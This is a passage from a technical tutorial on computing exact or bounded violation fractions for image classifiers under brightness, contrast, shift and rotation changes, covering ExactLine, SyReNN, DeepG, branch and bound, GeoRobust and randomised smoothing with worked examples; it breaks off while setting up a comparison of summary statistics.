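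A large network has far too many linear pieces to list, but a single line crosses relatively few of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every piece on a given line. The first three steps below are ExactLine for a ReLU network, and the last two turn its output into a violation fraction:

1. Compute the weighted sum of each first-layer unit at both ends of the line. Call the two values $Q_i$ and $R_i$ for unit $i$.
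2. If they have opposite signs, the unit switches at the share
$$t_i = \frac{Q_i}{Q_i - R_i}$$
of the way along. Cut the line at every such point.
3. Each piece is still straight after passing through the layer, so repeat the first two steps on each piece for the next layer, and so on to the last. Linear functions preserve proportions, so a cut 30% of the way along a piece in a later layer is also 30% of the way along that piece of the original line.
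4. On each final piece, solve for the points where a rival's score equals the score of the correct class $c$.
5. Add up the lengths on which some rival beats $c$, and divide by the length of the whole range.

With many classes, each rival class can outscore the correct class at only one end of a piece, so the settings classified correctly on that piece form a single interval and the failures form at most two. If some settings are more likely than others, a failing interval from $a$ to $b$ contributes $F(b) - F(a)$ instead of its length, where $F(\beta)$ is the probability of a setting below $\beta$.

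Unlike a grid, ExactLine can't miss a narrow failure between two sample points. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and varied the distance to an approaching plane. They found a short interval of "strong left" advice in the middle of a "weak left" stretch, which did not appear in a plot made from samples.

### A two-pixel example

Take an image with two pixels, $x = (0.6, 0.2)$, and let the brightness offset $\beta$ run from −0.2 to 0.4, which keeps both pixels between 0 and 1. The network has two hidden units,

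$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(0.2 - x_2),$$

and the correct class leads its only rival by $0.2 - h_1 - 2h_2$.

Brightening changes the pixels to $0.6 + \beta$ and $0.2 + \beta$. The sum inside the first unit is then $2\beta - 0.2$, which runs from −0.6 to 0.6 over the range. By the formula in step 2, the unit switches halfway along, at $\beta = 0.1$. The sum inside the second unit is $-\beta$, which runs from 0.2 to −0.4, so that unit switches a third of the way along, at $\beta = 0$. These two cuts leave three pieces:

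| Range of $\beta$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Lead of the correct class | Failing part | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0 | 0 | $-\beta$ | $0.2 + 2\beta$ | below −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | none | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | $2\beta - 0.2$ | 0 | $0.4 - 2\beta$ | above 0.2 | 0.2 |

The network fails in two separate intervals with a total length of 0.3, out of a range of 0.6, so the violation fraction is exactly 50%. Testing only the ends of the range would be misleading, because the network fails at both ends but is correct throughout the middle.

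### How many pieces a line crosses

For a network with $l$ ReLU layers of $d$ units each, the number of pieces on a line grows at most in proportion to $d^l$. Real networks stay far below this limit, because most units never switch on a given line. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the pieces between a black image and each CIFAR-10 test image, which is the line that contrast follows from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$. They later reported running times for 100 lines per network on a desktop processor when Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *SyReNN*, extended the method to two dimensions:

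| Convolutional network | Average pieces per line | Average seconds per line |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 1.8 |
| Large | 14,065 | 6.2 |

Each cut requires at most about one evaluation of the network. For the large network, computing an exact fraction therefore takes as much work as roughly 14,000 random draws. A few hundred draws take less work when the goal is to confirm that a fraction is below 5%. The exact method is more useful for very small tolerances, or when the user wants to know where the failures are.

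Networks trained to withstand worst-case pixel changes had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the image, so a more robust network may also be quicker to analyse.

One pass along a line can replace many yes/no questions. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, tested a prototype Airbus network with about 8,000 ReLU units. For each of 1,145 images, they asked whether the network withstood all contrast changes within each of nine ranges. A failure in a narrow range is also a failure in every wider one, so they could skip many questions, but they still had to run their proof software 3,915 times. Running ExactLine once per image would answer all nine questions by finding the nearest failure in each direction, and the remaining cuts would give the share of each range that fails.

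### Two parameters and polygons

When brightness and contrast vary together, the parameter box is a rectangle, and SyReNN cuts it into polygons. It stores each polygon as a list of corners in order around the edge. For each unit in a layer, it computes the weighted sum at every corner. If some sums are positive and others negative, the unit switches along a straight line through the polygon. SyReNN places a new corner on each of the two edges this line crosses, using the same proportion as in ExactLine, and splits the polygon in two. Once no unit in the layer switches inside any polygon, it moves to the next layer.

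Within each final polygon, the boundary between two classes is a single straight line, as Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, point out. One more cut for each rival class separates the failures. If a failing polygon has corners $(\alpha_j, \beta_j)$ in order, with the first corner repeated at the end, its area is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} \left| \sum_j (\alpha_j \beta_{j+1} - \alpha_{j+1} \beta_j) \right|.$$

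Suppose that contrast in the two-pixel example also varies, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. The pixels become $0.6\alpha + \beta$ and $0.2\alpha + \beta$, and the units switch along the lines $0.8\alpha + 2\beta = 1$ and $0.2\alpha + \beta = 0.2$. These lines don't cross inside the rectangle, so they divide it into three pieces. The network fails in two regions:

- *Too bright:* above the line $\beta = 0.6 - 0.4\alpha$, a triangle with area 0.05.
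- *Too dark:* below the line $\beta = 0.1 - 0.2\alpha$, a trapezium with area 0.075.

The whole rectangle has an area of 0.3, so the violation fraction is 0.125/0.3, or 41.7%.

This calculation multiplies by $\alpha$ before adding $\beta$. If the software adds first, the image is $\alpha x + \alpha\beta$, which is not linear in the two parameters together. Replacing $\beta$ with $\kappa = \alpha\beta$ makes it linear again and turns the rectangle into a trapezium. We can still cut this into polygons, but equal areas no longer have equal probability, so we integrate $1/\alpha$ over each failing polygon instead of taking its area.

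In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur timed SyReNN on eight two-dimensional slices of ACAS Xu's inputs. It divided each slice into 30,769 to 38,965 pieces in 10 to 13 seconds. DeepPoly, a tool that computes guaranteed but approximate bounds, took more than two minutes per slice with a grid of 100 × 100 cells and still produced imprecise class boundaries.

Exact computation is harder for image networks. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) describes a later exact method for two-dimensional slices. The method took 134 seconds to find 132,000 pieces for an untrained network with about 8,000 inputs and a single layer of 1,000 units. For VGG16, a deep image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces. At that rate, a slice with 30,000 pieces would take three and a half hours per image.

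### Clipping as an extra layer

Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 puts kinks in the line, but it is itself piecewise linear. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write it with two ReLU units per pixel:

$$\min(\max(z, 0), 1) = \text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z - 1).$$

For example, a value of 1.2 becomes 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. We can add these units as a layer in front of the network, with $z = \alpha x_i + \beta$ for pixel value $i$, and run ExactLine or SyReNN on the enlarged network without changing either algorithm.

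In the two-parameter example, the second pixel falls to −0.1 in the darkest corner of the rectangle. Clipping raises it to 0 and adds a cut along the line $0.2\alpha + \beta = 0$. But this network fails whenever the second pixel is below 0.1, so the violation fraction stays at 41.7%.

A CIFAR-10 image needs 6,144 clipping units, but they produce far fewer cuts when only brightness varies, because pixels with the same value clip at the same offset. Image files usually store 256 levels. With 256 levels, all the clipping points are multiples of 1/255, and only 153 of these multiples lie between −0.3 and 0.3.

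### Shifts along one axis

A horizontal shift with bilinear interpolation also gives straight lines. Let $X_k$ be the image shifted by $k$ whole pixels, and suppose that we shift it by $k + t$ pixels, with $t$ between 0 and 1. Each new pixel value is then a weighted average of two neighbours in the same row, and the weights are the same everywhere in the image:

$$T(x; k + t) = (1 - t)\,X_k + t\,X_{k+1}.$$

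As $t$ grows from 0 to 1, the image moves in a straight line from one whole-pixel shift to the next. A range from −3 to 3 pixels therefore gives six straight segments joining seven images. We run ExactLine on each segment and average the failing shares. The method works with black borders, mirrored borders or a window moving over a larger photograph, because the choice only changes the images $X_k$.

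If horizontal and vertical shifts vary independently, the images no longer lie on flat pieces. Consider a single white pixel on a black background. After a shift by $t$ horizontally and $r$ vertically, the value at its old position is

$$(1 - t)(1 - r) = 1 - t - r + tr.$$

The product $tr$ makes this a curved surface. On the straight path from $(t, r) = (1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, the value is 0 at both ends but 0.25 in the middle, so the function can't be linear. Even a shift along a fixed diagonal, with $t = r$, gives a curve, $(1 - t)^2$. The units now switch along curves, so SyReNN can't cut the box into polygons.

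For a fixed vertical shift, however, the image still moves in straight lines as the horizontal shift varies. We can therefore draw the vertical shift at random, compute the exact failing share over all horizontal shifts, and average over many draws. This estimate is right on average, and Hoeffding's inequality still applies because each share lies between 0 and 1. Each draw takes more computation than testing a single random setting, but the error is typically smaller for the same number of draws because we sample only the vertical shift.

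Mohapatra and colleagues allow only whole-pixel shifts, which need no interpolation, and test them all. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 images, and the fraction is the number of failures divided by 49. This fraction is also exact, but it is a different quantity because it leaves out the slightly blurred images at fractional shifts.

### When there are too many pieces

Exact computation can run out of memory on large networks, even in one dimension. On ImageNet networks, ExactLine often needed hundreds of gigabytes to store the values at its thousands of cuts, so Sotoudeh and Thakur split the line into sections and processed them separately. Their 2019 version took over an hour on such networks because of very large max-pooling layers.

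A compromise is to compute part of the line exactly and bound the rest. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, did this for a network that generates faces and a second network that detects attributes such as baldness in them. They measured how much of the straight line between the internal codes of two faces kept the same attributes. The two networks had almost 100,000 units in total, and the exact method often ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics card.

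The tool ApproxLine replaces each group of short neighbouring pieces with a box, which stores only the smallest and largest value of each unit, and records what share of the line the box represents. If all the scores in a box lie on the failing side of the class boundary, its whole share counts as failing. If the box extends across the boundary, its share counts towards the upper bound on the failures but not the lower one. In a test on 100 pairs of faces, the bounds were on average less than 0.2 percentage points apart and took under 30 seconds to compute, while random sampling often failed to reach that precision within a minute. Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds are certain to contain the true fraction, apart from rounding errors.

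### More parameters, smooth networks and curved paths

With three or more parameters, the pieces are solids with faces, edges and corners, and the algorithm has to record how these fit together. In two dimensions, it only needs the order of the corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur experimented with higher dimensions but found that keeping these records took too much computation. *SplineCam* is also limited to two-dimensional slices, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension to higher dimensions as future research.

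The method also requires a piecewise-linear network. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote in 2021 that nearly all the leading image classifiers supplied with the PyTorch software library met this condition. Vision transformers, which have since become common, do not meet it, because they use smooth activation functions and multiply computed values by one another. Older networks that use the smooth function tanh do not meet it either, although SyReNN supports "hard tanh", which approximates tanh with three straight segments. The network can still end in a softmax layer, which converts scores into probabilities, because softmax does not change the order of the classes.

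Some lighting changes, such as gamma correction, follow a curve even though they have only one parameter. Gamma correction raises each pixel value to a power $g$. As $g$ goes from 1 to 2, the pixels (0.5, 0.25) become (0.25, 0.0625). At $g = 1.5$ they are about (0.354, 0.125), but the straight line between the two ends passes through (0.354, 0.140). Cutting the curve into short straight segments gives a close approximation, but the computation is exact only if we also bound the error. Rotation and scaling have the same problem. A gamma correction with a fixed power causes no problem if it comes before the brightness change, since the image still moves in a straight line as the brightness changes.

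ExactLine and SyReNN use floating-point numbers, so they can misplace the cuts slightly. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the errors are small in practice, and suggest repeating the calculation at higher precision when a user needs certainty. An error $e$ in the correct class's lead moves the point where the lead reaches zero by $e$ divided by the lead's slope, so the fraction is least reliable where the lead stays close to zero over a long stretch.

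If the transformed image is rounded to 256 levels before it reaches the network, the straight line is only an approximation, but the exact fraction for brightness becomes even easier to compute. Every pixel moves by the same whole number of levels, so offsets between −0.3 and 0.3 can produce only 153 different images, each covering an equal share of the range. Testing all 153 gives the exact fraction for any network, including a vision transformer. For contrast, different pixel values mostly change level at different factors, so testing every distinct image for factors between 0.7 and 1.3 could require more than 10,000 images.

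## Guaranteed bounds for rotation, scaling and combined transformations

A rotating image follows a curved path in pixel space, so we can't cut the path into straight pieces and solve a linear equation on each. Instead, we can enclose all the images from a small range of angles in a simpler set and try to prove that the network is right, or wrong, on the whole set. Adding up the ranges proved wrong gives a lower bound on the violation fraction, and adding up the ranges not proved right gives an upper bound, both without sampling error.

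The path is curved for two reasons. As the angle $\varphi$ changes, the point of the old image from which a new pixel takes its value moves along an arc. Bilinear interpolation then multiplies a row weight by a column weight. As long as the point stays between the same four old pixels, the new value has the form

$$a_0 + a_1\cos\varphi + a_2\sin\varphi + a_3\cos 2\varphi + a_4\sin 2\varphi,$$

and the coefficients change when the point moves on to another four. In a CIFAR-10 image, such changes occur at several thousand different angles between −30° and 30°.

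For rotation alone, an exact calculation is still possible in principle. A weighted sum of these expressions has the same form, so we could find where a ReLU unit switches by solving a fourth-degree equation in $\tan(\varphi/2)$. For scaling alone, the pixel values are quadratic in $1/s$. But we would need new equations for every unit on each of the thousands of stretches. When rotation, scaling and shifts vary together, the failing settings also form solids with curved faces. Enclosures avoid this work and handle combined and single transformations the same way.

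### Two linear functions for each pixel

The simplest enclosure records the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the range. This discards how the pixels vary together. Suppose one pixel is $0.5 + \theta$ and another is $0.5 - \theta$, with $\theta$ between −0.3 and 0.3. Their sum is always 1, but the two intervals, each from 0.2 to 0.8, allow any sum from 0.4 to 1.6. A proof based on intervals therefore has to cover many images that no setting of the transformation produces.

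Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, which encloses each pixel value between two linear functions of the parameters. Such an enclosure is a *relaxation*, a simpler set, described by linear constraints, that contains every image the transformation can produce. In the two-pixel example it would be exact, because both values are linear in $\theta$. For a rotated image, DeepG finds the lower function in three steps:

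1. *Sample.* Compute the pixel's value at some random settings. Use linear programming to find the linear function that lies below all these values and as close to them as possible on average.
2. *Bound the error.* Between the samples, this function may rise above the true pixel value. Within any small cell of settings, the excess is at most its value at the centre plus half the cell's width times the steepest possible slope. Split the cell with the highest such limit, and repeat until the limit is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the largest excess found.
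3. *Correct.* Lower the function by the largest excess found plus $\varepsilon$.

The upper function comes from the same procedure with the directions reversed. With several parameters, step 2 uses one slope for each.

Balunović and colleagues follow one pixel of a handwritten digit as the rotation angle goes from 0 to $\pi/4$ radians, or 45°. At the sampled angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, its value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Step 1 gives the line $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$, which touches the first and last samples. In step 2, the excess is 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.02, so step 3 lowers the line by 0.10, to $0.97 - 0.90\varphi$. This bound is *sound*, meaning it provably holds at every angle in the range, not only the five sampled. It would still be sound if the samples were poorly chosen, though looser.

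DeepG passes the functions for all pixels to DeepPoly, a verifier that tries to prove statements about the network's output by carrying linear bounds through the network layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible lead over every other class is positive, the network classifies the image correctly at every setting in the range.

In the 2019 experiments, DeepG certified 87.8% of correctly classified MNIST digits for rotations up to 30° either way, compared with 7.1% for intervals. For shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77.0% and intervals certified none. DeepG could also handle a network with 312,000 neurons, but only for rotations up to 2°. It certified 91.1% of the CIFAR-10 images for those rotations, and the verifier took an average of 528 seconds per image.

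A failure to certify is weak evidence that a network is not robust. When scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness all varied slightly, DeepG certified 34.0% of the digits, yet testing 100 randomly drawn transformations per image revealed no failures on any digit. The uncertified 66% may be robust, with an enclosure too loose to prove it, or they may have failures that the random tests missed.

### From a verdict to a fraction

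DeepG already splits the parameter box into cells and runs the verifier on each. It certifies an image only if every cell passes, so an image with 11 proven cells out of 12 gets the same result as an image with none. To bound the violation fraction, we keep the result for each cell and also try to prove failures:

- A cell is *safe* if the correct class's lowest possible lead over every rival is positive.
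- A cell is *violating* if one rival's lowest possible lead over the correct class is positive. That rival then beats the correct class throughout the cell.
- Any other cell is *undecided*, and we split it and try again.

As with ApproxLine's boxes, the total share of the violating cells is a lower bound on the violation fraction, and adding the undecided cells gives an upper bound. If one rival class has the highest score in the left half of a cell and another has it in the right half, the cell may stay undecided at first, even though every setting in it is a violation. Splitting the cell soon separates the two classes.

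Suppose a network is right at all angles from −30° to 30° except between 13° and 26.5°, so that the true fraction is 22.5%. We divide the range into 12 cells of 5°. The eight cells below 10° are safe, the two from 15° to 25° are violating, and the cells from 10° to 15° and from 25° to 30° each contain a change of answer and are undecided. The fraction therefore lies between 2/12 and 4/12, or 16.7% and 33.3%. Halving the undecided cells narrows the bounds:

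| Width of undecided cells | Proven violating | Undecided | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 10° | 10° | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 2.5° | 10° | 5° | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 1.25° | 12.5° | 2.5° | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| 0.625° | 13.125° | 1.25° | 21.9% | 24.0% |

We can stop as soon as the bounds are tight enough to accept or reject the image at the user's tolerance. For a tolerance of 15%, the first row is enough to reject the image, and for a tolerance of 30%, the second row is enough to accept it.

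The table assumes that the enclosure decides every cell in which the answer doesn't change. A real enclosure also leaves undecided some cells next to those where the answer changes, because the correct class's lead is close to zero there. This widens the bounds at each stage, but they still contain the true fraction.

### Probabilistic branch and bound

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, give the general form of this calculation for a network whose inputs are random. In terms of the violation fraction, their algorithm works as follows:

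1. Start with the whole box as one cell, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
2. Select a batch of cells with the highest probability, since deciding these would improve the bounds most.
3. Bound the strongest rival's lead over each cell.
4. Add the probability of each violating cell to the lower bound, and subtract the probability of each safe cell from the upper bound.
5. Split each undecided cell in two along one parameter, and return to step 2.

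In step 5, the algorithm can split the longest side, or use a cheap interval calculation to predict which split will help most.

Boetius and colleagues apply the method to questions such as whether a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants nearly as often as others. On a robustness problem for the aircraft network ACAS Xu, it took an average of 21 seconds, while an earlier tool took 33 minutes. They don't present it as a method for rotated images, and the papers on DeepG and its successors report certified images rather than violation fractions, so the combination described here is assembled from published methods. The random inputs are the angle, scale and other parameters, and the transformation is the first layer of the network. The parts should fit together, because Boetius and colleagues' algorithm works on networks that the library auto_LiRPA can bound, and Cohen and colleagues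 have added a newer version of DeepG to that library as a layer.

The distribution doesn't have to be uniform, because the algorithm uses only the probability of each cell. For example, if a camera's tilt and sideways shift are correlated and jointly normal, we can write them as $A z + \mu$, where the components of $z$ are independent standard normal variables, and split the space of $z$ instead. The allowed settings don't have to form a box either. If we exclude combinations of brightness and contrast that turn an image black, and linear inequalities describe the rest, we can enclose the allowed set in a box, bound the probability that a setting is both allowed and failing, and divide that bound by the probability that a setting is allowed.

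Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds are sound at every stage. They also prove that the bounds converge to the true probability if exact ties have probability zero, the splitting keeps returning to every parameter, and the enclosure shrinks to a point as the cell does. DeepG with a fixed tolerance fails the last condition because step 3 can leave up to $\varepsilon$ of slack on each side of a pixel's value however small the cell is, so the tolerance must shrink along with the cells. Rounding error in the computer's arithmetic is another gap, which Boetius and colleagues leave for later work.

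### How the cost grows with the number of parameters

Undecided cells lie along the boundary between safe and violating settings. For one parameter, this boundary consists of a few points. The example has two, so each round tests only four new cells, the two halves of each undecided cell. After eight rounds we have tested 44 cells, and the bounds are 0.065 percentage points apart. Random sampling would need about 18 million draws to match that precision at 99.9% confidence, although testing a cell takes far more work than testing one image.

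For $d$ parameters, the boundary is a surface of $d-1$ dimensions. If we divide each side of the box into $m$ parts, a boundary that runs diagonally through the box crosses roughly $m^{d-1}$ of the $m^d$ cells. The gap between the bounds is therefore about $1/m$, and halving it multiplies the number of undecided cells by $2^{d-1}$. With $m = 128$, the gap is below 1%, and the boundary crosses about 16,000 cells for three parameters and 34 billion for six.

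Halving the error of a random sample takes four times as many draws, however many parameters there are. By this measure, cell splitting improves faster than sampling for one or two parameters, at the same rate for three, and more slowly for four or more. With six parameters, we could sample some of them, as we did earlier with vertical shifts. We would draw the shifts and lighting at random, then bound the failing share over angle and scale for each draw.

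### Tighter enclosures or smaller cells

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, tightened the enclosure by using several lines on each side of a pixel's curve. The lower bound at each setting is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines. Their experiments used two lines per side. They obtained the lines by sampling and correction, much as DeepG does, then passed them to VENUS, a verifier that is slower but more precise than DeepPoly.

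The extra line helped most when a single enclosure covered the whole range. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, with a limit of 30 minutes per image, the certified share rose from 20% to 48% for rotations up to 10° and from zero to 32% for small shifts. The extra line helped much less when several enclosures each covered part of the range. On CIFAR-10 with rotations up to 2° and a slight shear, DeepG had certified 54.2% of the images. The VENUS verifier certified 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with two, so nearly all the improvement came from the verifier.

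Cohen and colleagues took the opposite approach in Super-DeepG (April 2026), which needs less computation per cell and so can use many more cells. For one parameter, the best line in DeepG's first step must touch at least one sample, so Super-DeepG replaces the linear programme with a formula applied to each sample in turn. It also replaces the repeated splitting in the second step with a fixed grid of $N$ intervals. If $L$ is the steepest possible slope and $w$ is the width of the cell, the correction allows for a change of $Lw/2N$ beyond the values at the intervals' midpoints. A graphics processor can do this for all pixels at once, and the allowance shrinks with the cell, as convergence requires.

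| Method | Images and rotation range | Cells | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | MNIST, ±30° | 10 | 86% | 48 |
| Two lines per side | MNIST, ±30° | 10 | 91% | 28 |
| DeepG | MNIST, ±30° | 60 | 98% | 211 |
| Super-DeepG | MNIST, ±30° | 60 | 98% | 0.40 |
| DeepG | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 20 | 65% | 2,390 |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 20 | 65% | 1.9 |
| Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet, ±5° | 500 | 18% | 3.7 |

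The percentages are shares of all the test images, including those that the network gets wrong without any rotation. The MNIST network classifies 98% of the unrotated images correctly, so with 60 cells the proof succeeds on every image that could pass. The 12% that DeepG left uncertified with ten cells were therefore all robust. The CIFAR-10 network classifies 74% of the unrotated images correctly, so it remains unknown whether 9% of the images are robust. DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics processor, which partly explains the difference in speed.

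Small cells have an extra advantage when we measure violation fractions. Even the tightest enclosure can't decide a cell that contains both right and wrong answers, so we have to split the cells along the boundary anyway. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG needed roughly 0.1 seconds per cell. At that rate, the 44 cells in the example would take about four seconds, although small batches use a graphics processor less efficiently.

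### Camera movements in three dimensions

Rotating a flat picture imitates a camera that rolls around its line of sight. If the camera instead turns sideways by an angle $\psi$ (yaw), one side of the scene grows and the other shrinks. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (May 2026) extends the enclosures to such changes. A homography is the map between two views of the same flat surface. For yaw, the new pixel in column $u$ takes its value from column

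$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + (u - x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u - x_c)\sin\psi}$$

of the old image, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $x_c$ the central column. A similar formula gives the row. The denominator can reach zero, which would make the slope unbounded and the correction impossible. In the experiments this happened only at 72° or more, well outside the tested ranges, so the method could compute a maximum slope and correct the lines as before.

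The formula for yaw holds for any scene, because the camera turns in place. If the camera also moves, the method requires a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it.

With each parameter varying separately over the range shown, the paper reports these certified shares for 100 images from each collection:

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
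|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Computing the enclosures took an average of 42 seconds on MNIST and about 31 minutes on CIFAR-10. On the traffic signs, the verifier took an average of 89 minutes, and 178 of the runs over all camera movements reached the time limit. In a separate test on a network that detects whether a runway is visible, the method certified 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

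On MNIST, the certified share under yaw fell from 76% for a range of 1° to 25% for 5° and zero for 10°. The fall could occur because a wider range contains more real failures or because it makes the pixel curves harder to enclose, and these figures don't separate the two effects. Dividing the 10° range into cells would help to separate them, since proven violating cells can only come from real failures.

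### Networks trained for certification

The certified share also depends on how easy a network is to analyse. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in several ways and tested it on shifts of up to 2 pixels. After ordinary training, DeepG certified 12.0% of the images. Training on shifted digits raised this to 46.5%, and adding training against worst-case pixel changes raised it to 77.0%. With that last addition, the share of images on which random draws found a failure fell only from 4.0% to 1.0%, so most of the gain from 46.5% to 77.0% seems to come from the network being easier to verify.

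In 2022, Yang and colleagues trained networks for a fast verifier called FGV, which uses plain intervals on extremely small cells. For rotations up to 10° on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues ran FGV with cells of 0.0002°, or 100,000 for the whole range. It certified 63.2% of images, taking about one second per image, and Super-DeepG certified the same percentage with 1,600 cells. On the DeepG network, which was not trained for FGV, FGV certified at most 23%, even with cells a hundred times smaller, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

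The share of images certified as robust excludes both images on which the network fails and images that are hard to analyse. Bounds on the violation fraction distinguish the two cases, because real failures raise the lower bound, while an analysis that is too loose leaves a wide gap between the bounds.

### Searching for the worst setting

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a tool that also divides the parameter box into cells but searches for the single setting at which the correct class's lead is smallest. It needs only the network's scores, so it works on vision transformers and other networks whose internal structure makes their outputs hard to bound.

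GeoRobust tests the centre of each cell, picks cells that are either large or have a small lead at the centre, and divides those into thirds. Because it keeps returning to the largest cells, it eventually explores the whole box. If the lead changes by at most $K$ over a unit distance, with each side of the box scaled to length 1, then after $T$ rounds the smallest lead found exceeds the true minimum by less than

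$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters. Reducing this to a hundredth of $K$ takes about a hundred rounds for one parameter and a million for three.

The formula contains a constant that nobody usually knows. Wang and colleagues note that computing the smallest valid $K$ for a network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. In practice, GeoRobust uses the steepest slope it has measured between tested points, $\hat K$, and estimates the minimum as

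$$\ell_{\min} - \hat K \bar\sigma,$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest lead found and $\bar\sigma$ is the distance from the centre of its cell to a corner, measured along the sides. If the estimate is positive, GeoRobust reports the image as verified.

This estimate is valid only if the true minimum lies in that cell and the measured slope is steep enough, and neither is certain. The slope measured between two tested points is an average, so it can't exceed the steepest slope between them and may be much lower. Suppose the smallest lead found is 0.2, in a cell 1° wide, and the steepest measured slope is 0.1 per degree. The estimated minimum is then 0.15, and the image passes. But if the lead drops below zero in a strip 0.1° wide between two tested angles elsewhere, GeoRobust misses it, so "verified" is a weaker claim for GeoRobust than for DeepG.

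GeoRobust's estimates agreed well with exhaustive testing. For an ImageNet network under combined rotations up to 20°, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and scalings up to 10%, GeoRobust and a grid search both found 46% of images robust, while random sampling found 49%. On the Swin transformer, however, GeoRobust verified only 13.2% of the images, while 34.6% were still correctly classified under the worst transformations its search found. About a fifth of the images were therefore neither verified nor misclassified.

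A proven limit on the slope would also give bounds on the violation fraction. Suppose the correct class's lead changes by at most 0.1 per degree. If the class leads by 0.3 at some angle, all angles less than 3° away are safe, and if it trails by 0.3, they all fail. One test would then be enough to classify a range of settings without an enclosure. However, it is difficult to find a limit that is both proven and small enough to be useful.

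### Guarantees for a majority vote

Another approach, randomised smoothing, changes the classifier by replacing the network's answer with its most common answer over many random changes to the input. Fischer, Baader and Vechev extended it from pixel noise to image transformations in 2020.

Suppose we rotate an image by random angles from a normal distribution with mean 0° and standard deviation $\sigma = 10°$, and the network is wrong for 5% of them. If somebody has already turned the image by $\gamma$, the total angles follow the same distribution centred on $\gamma$. The failures that gain probability fastest under this change are those at the far end of the distribution. In the worst case, the network fails at all angles above $1.645\sigma$, or 16.4°, and nowhere else. Half of the rotated copies then fail when $\gamma$ reaches 16.4°. The vote therefore stays correct for every turn smaller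 than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1 - 0.05) = 10° \times 1.645 = 16.4°,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse.

The 5% is usually estimated from random draws, so the radius also holds only at a given confidence level. If 50 of 1,000 draws fail, the failure probability could be as high as about 7.5% at 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to about 14.4°.

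The calculation also assumes that a turn by $\gamma$ followed by a turn by $\theta$ gives exactly the same image as a single turn by $\gamma + \theta$. In practice, turning an image twice means interpolating it twice, which blurs it more, and the two turns can lose different parts at the borders. A sound guarantee has to allow for this difference, so it certifies fewer images. In figures that Wang and colleagues compiled from earlier work, Fischer, Baader and Vechev's method certified 37% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations up to 10° and 22% for rotations up to 30°. A later smoothing method, TSS, certified 70.6% and 63.6%.

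The radius applies to the vote, not to the original network, which may misclassify an image rotated by 3° while the vote is still correct. To get the guarantee, a user has to run the network on many rotated copies of every image.

The same argument does, however, bound the original network's violation fraction when a camera is misaligned. If $v$ is the fraction for angles centred on 0°, the fraction $v_\gamma$ for angles centred on $\gamma$ satisfies

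$$v_\gamma \leq \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(v) + \frac{|\gamma|}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $v = 5\%$ and $\sigma = 10°$, the fraction is at most 12.6% for a camera mounted 5° off and at most 25.9% for one mounted 10° off, again without allowing for interpolation error. The earlier bound for a wrong distribution, $M$ times the measured fraction, doesn't apply here because the ratio of two normal densities shifted relative to each other has no upper limit.

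## Summarising over images and comparing networks

A test on 10,000 images produces 10,000 violation fractions, and to compare two networks we have to reduce these to a few numbers. Researchers mostly use three summaries:

- *The mean fraction* is the average of $v(x)$ over all images. Random accuracy is one minus the mean.
- *The share above a tolerance* is the percentage of images whose fraction exceeds some $\tau$, such as 5%.
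- *The share with any failure* is the percentage of images with at least one failing setting. One minus grid accuracy estimates it, usually a little too low, because a grid can miss failures.

Suppose network D fails at 10% of the settings on every image, while network E fails at every setting on 10% of the images and never fails on the rest.
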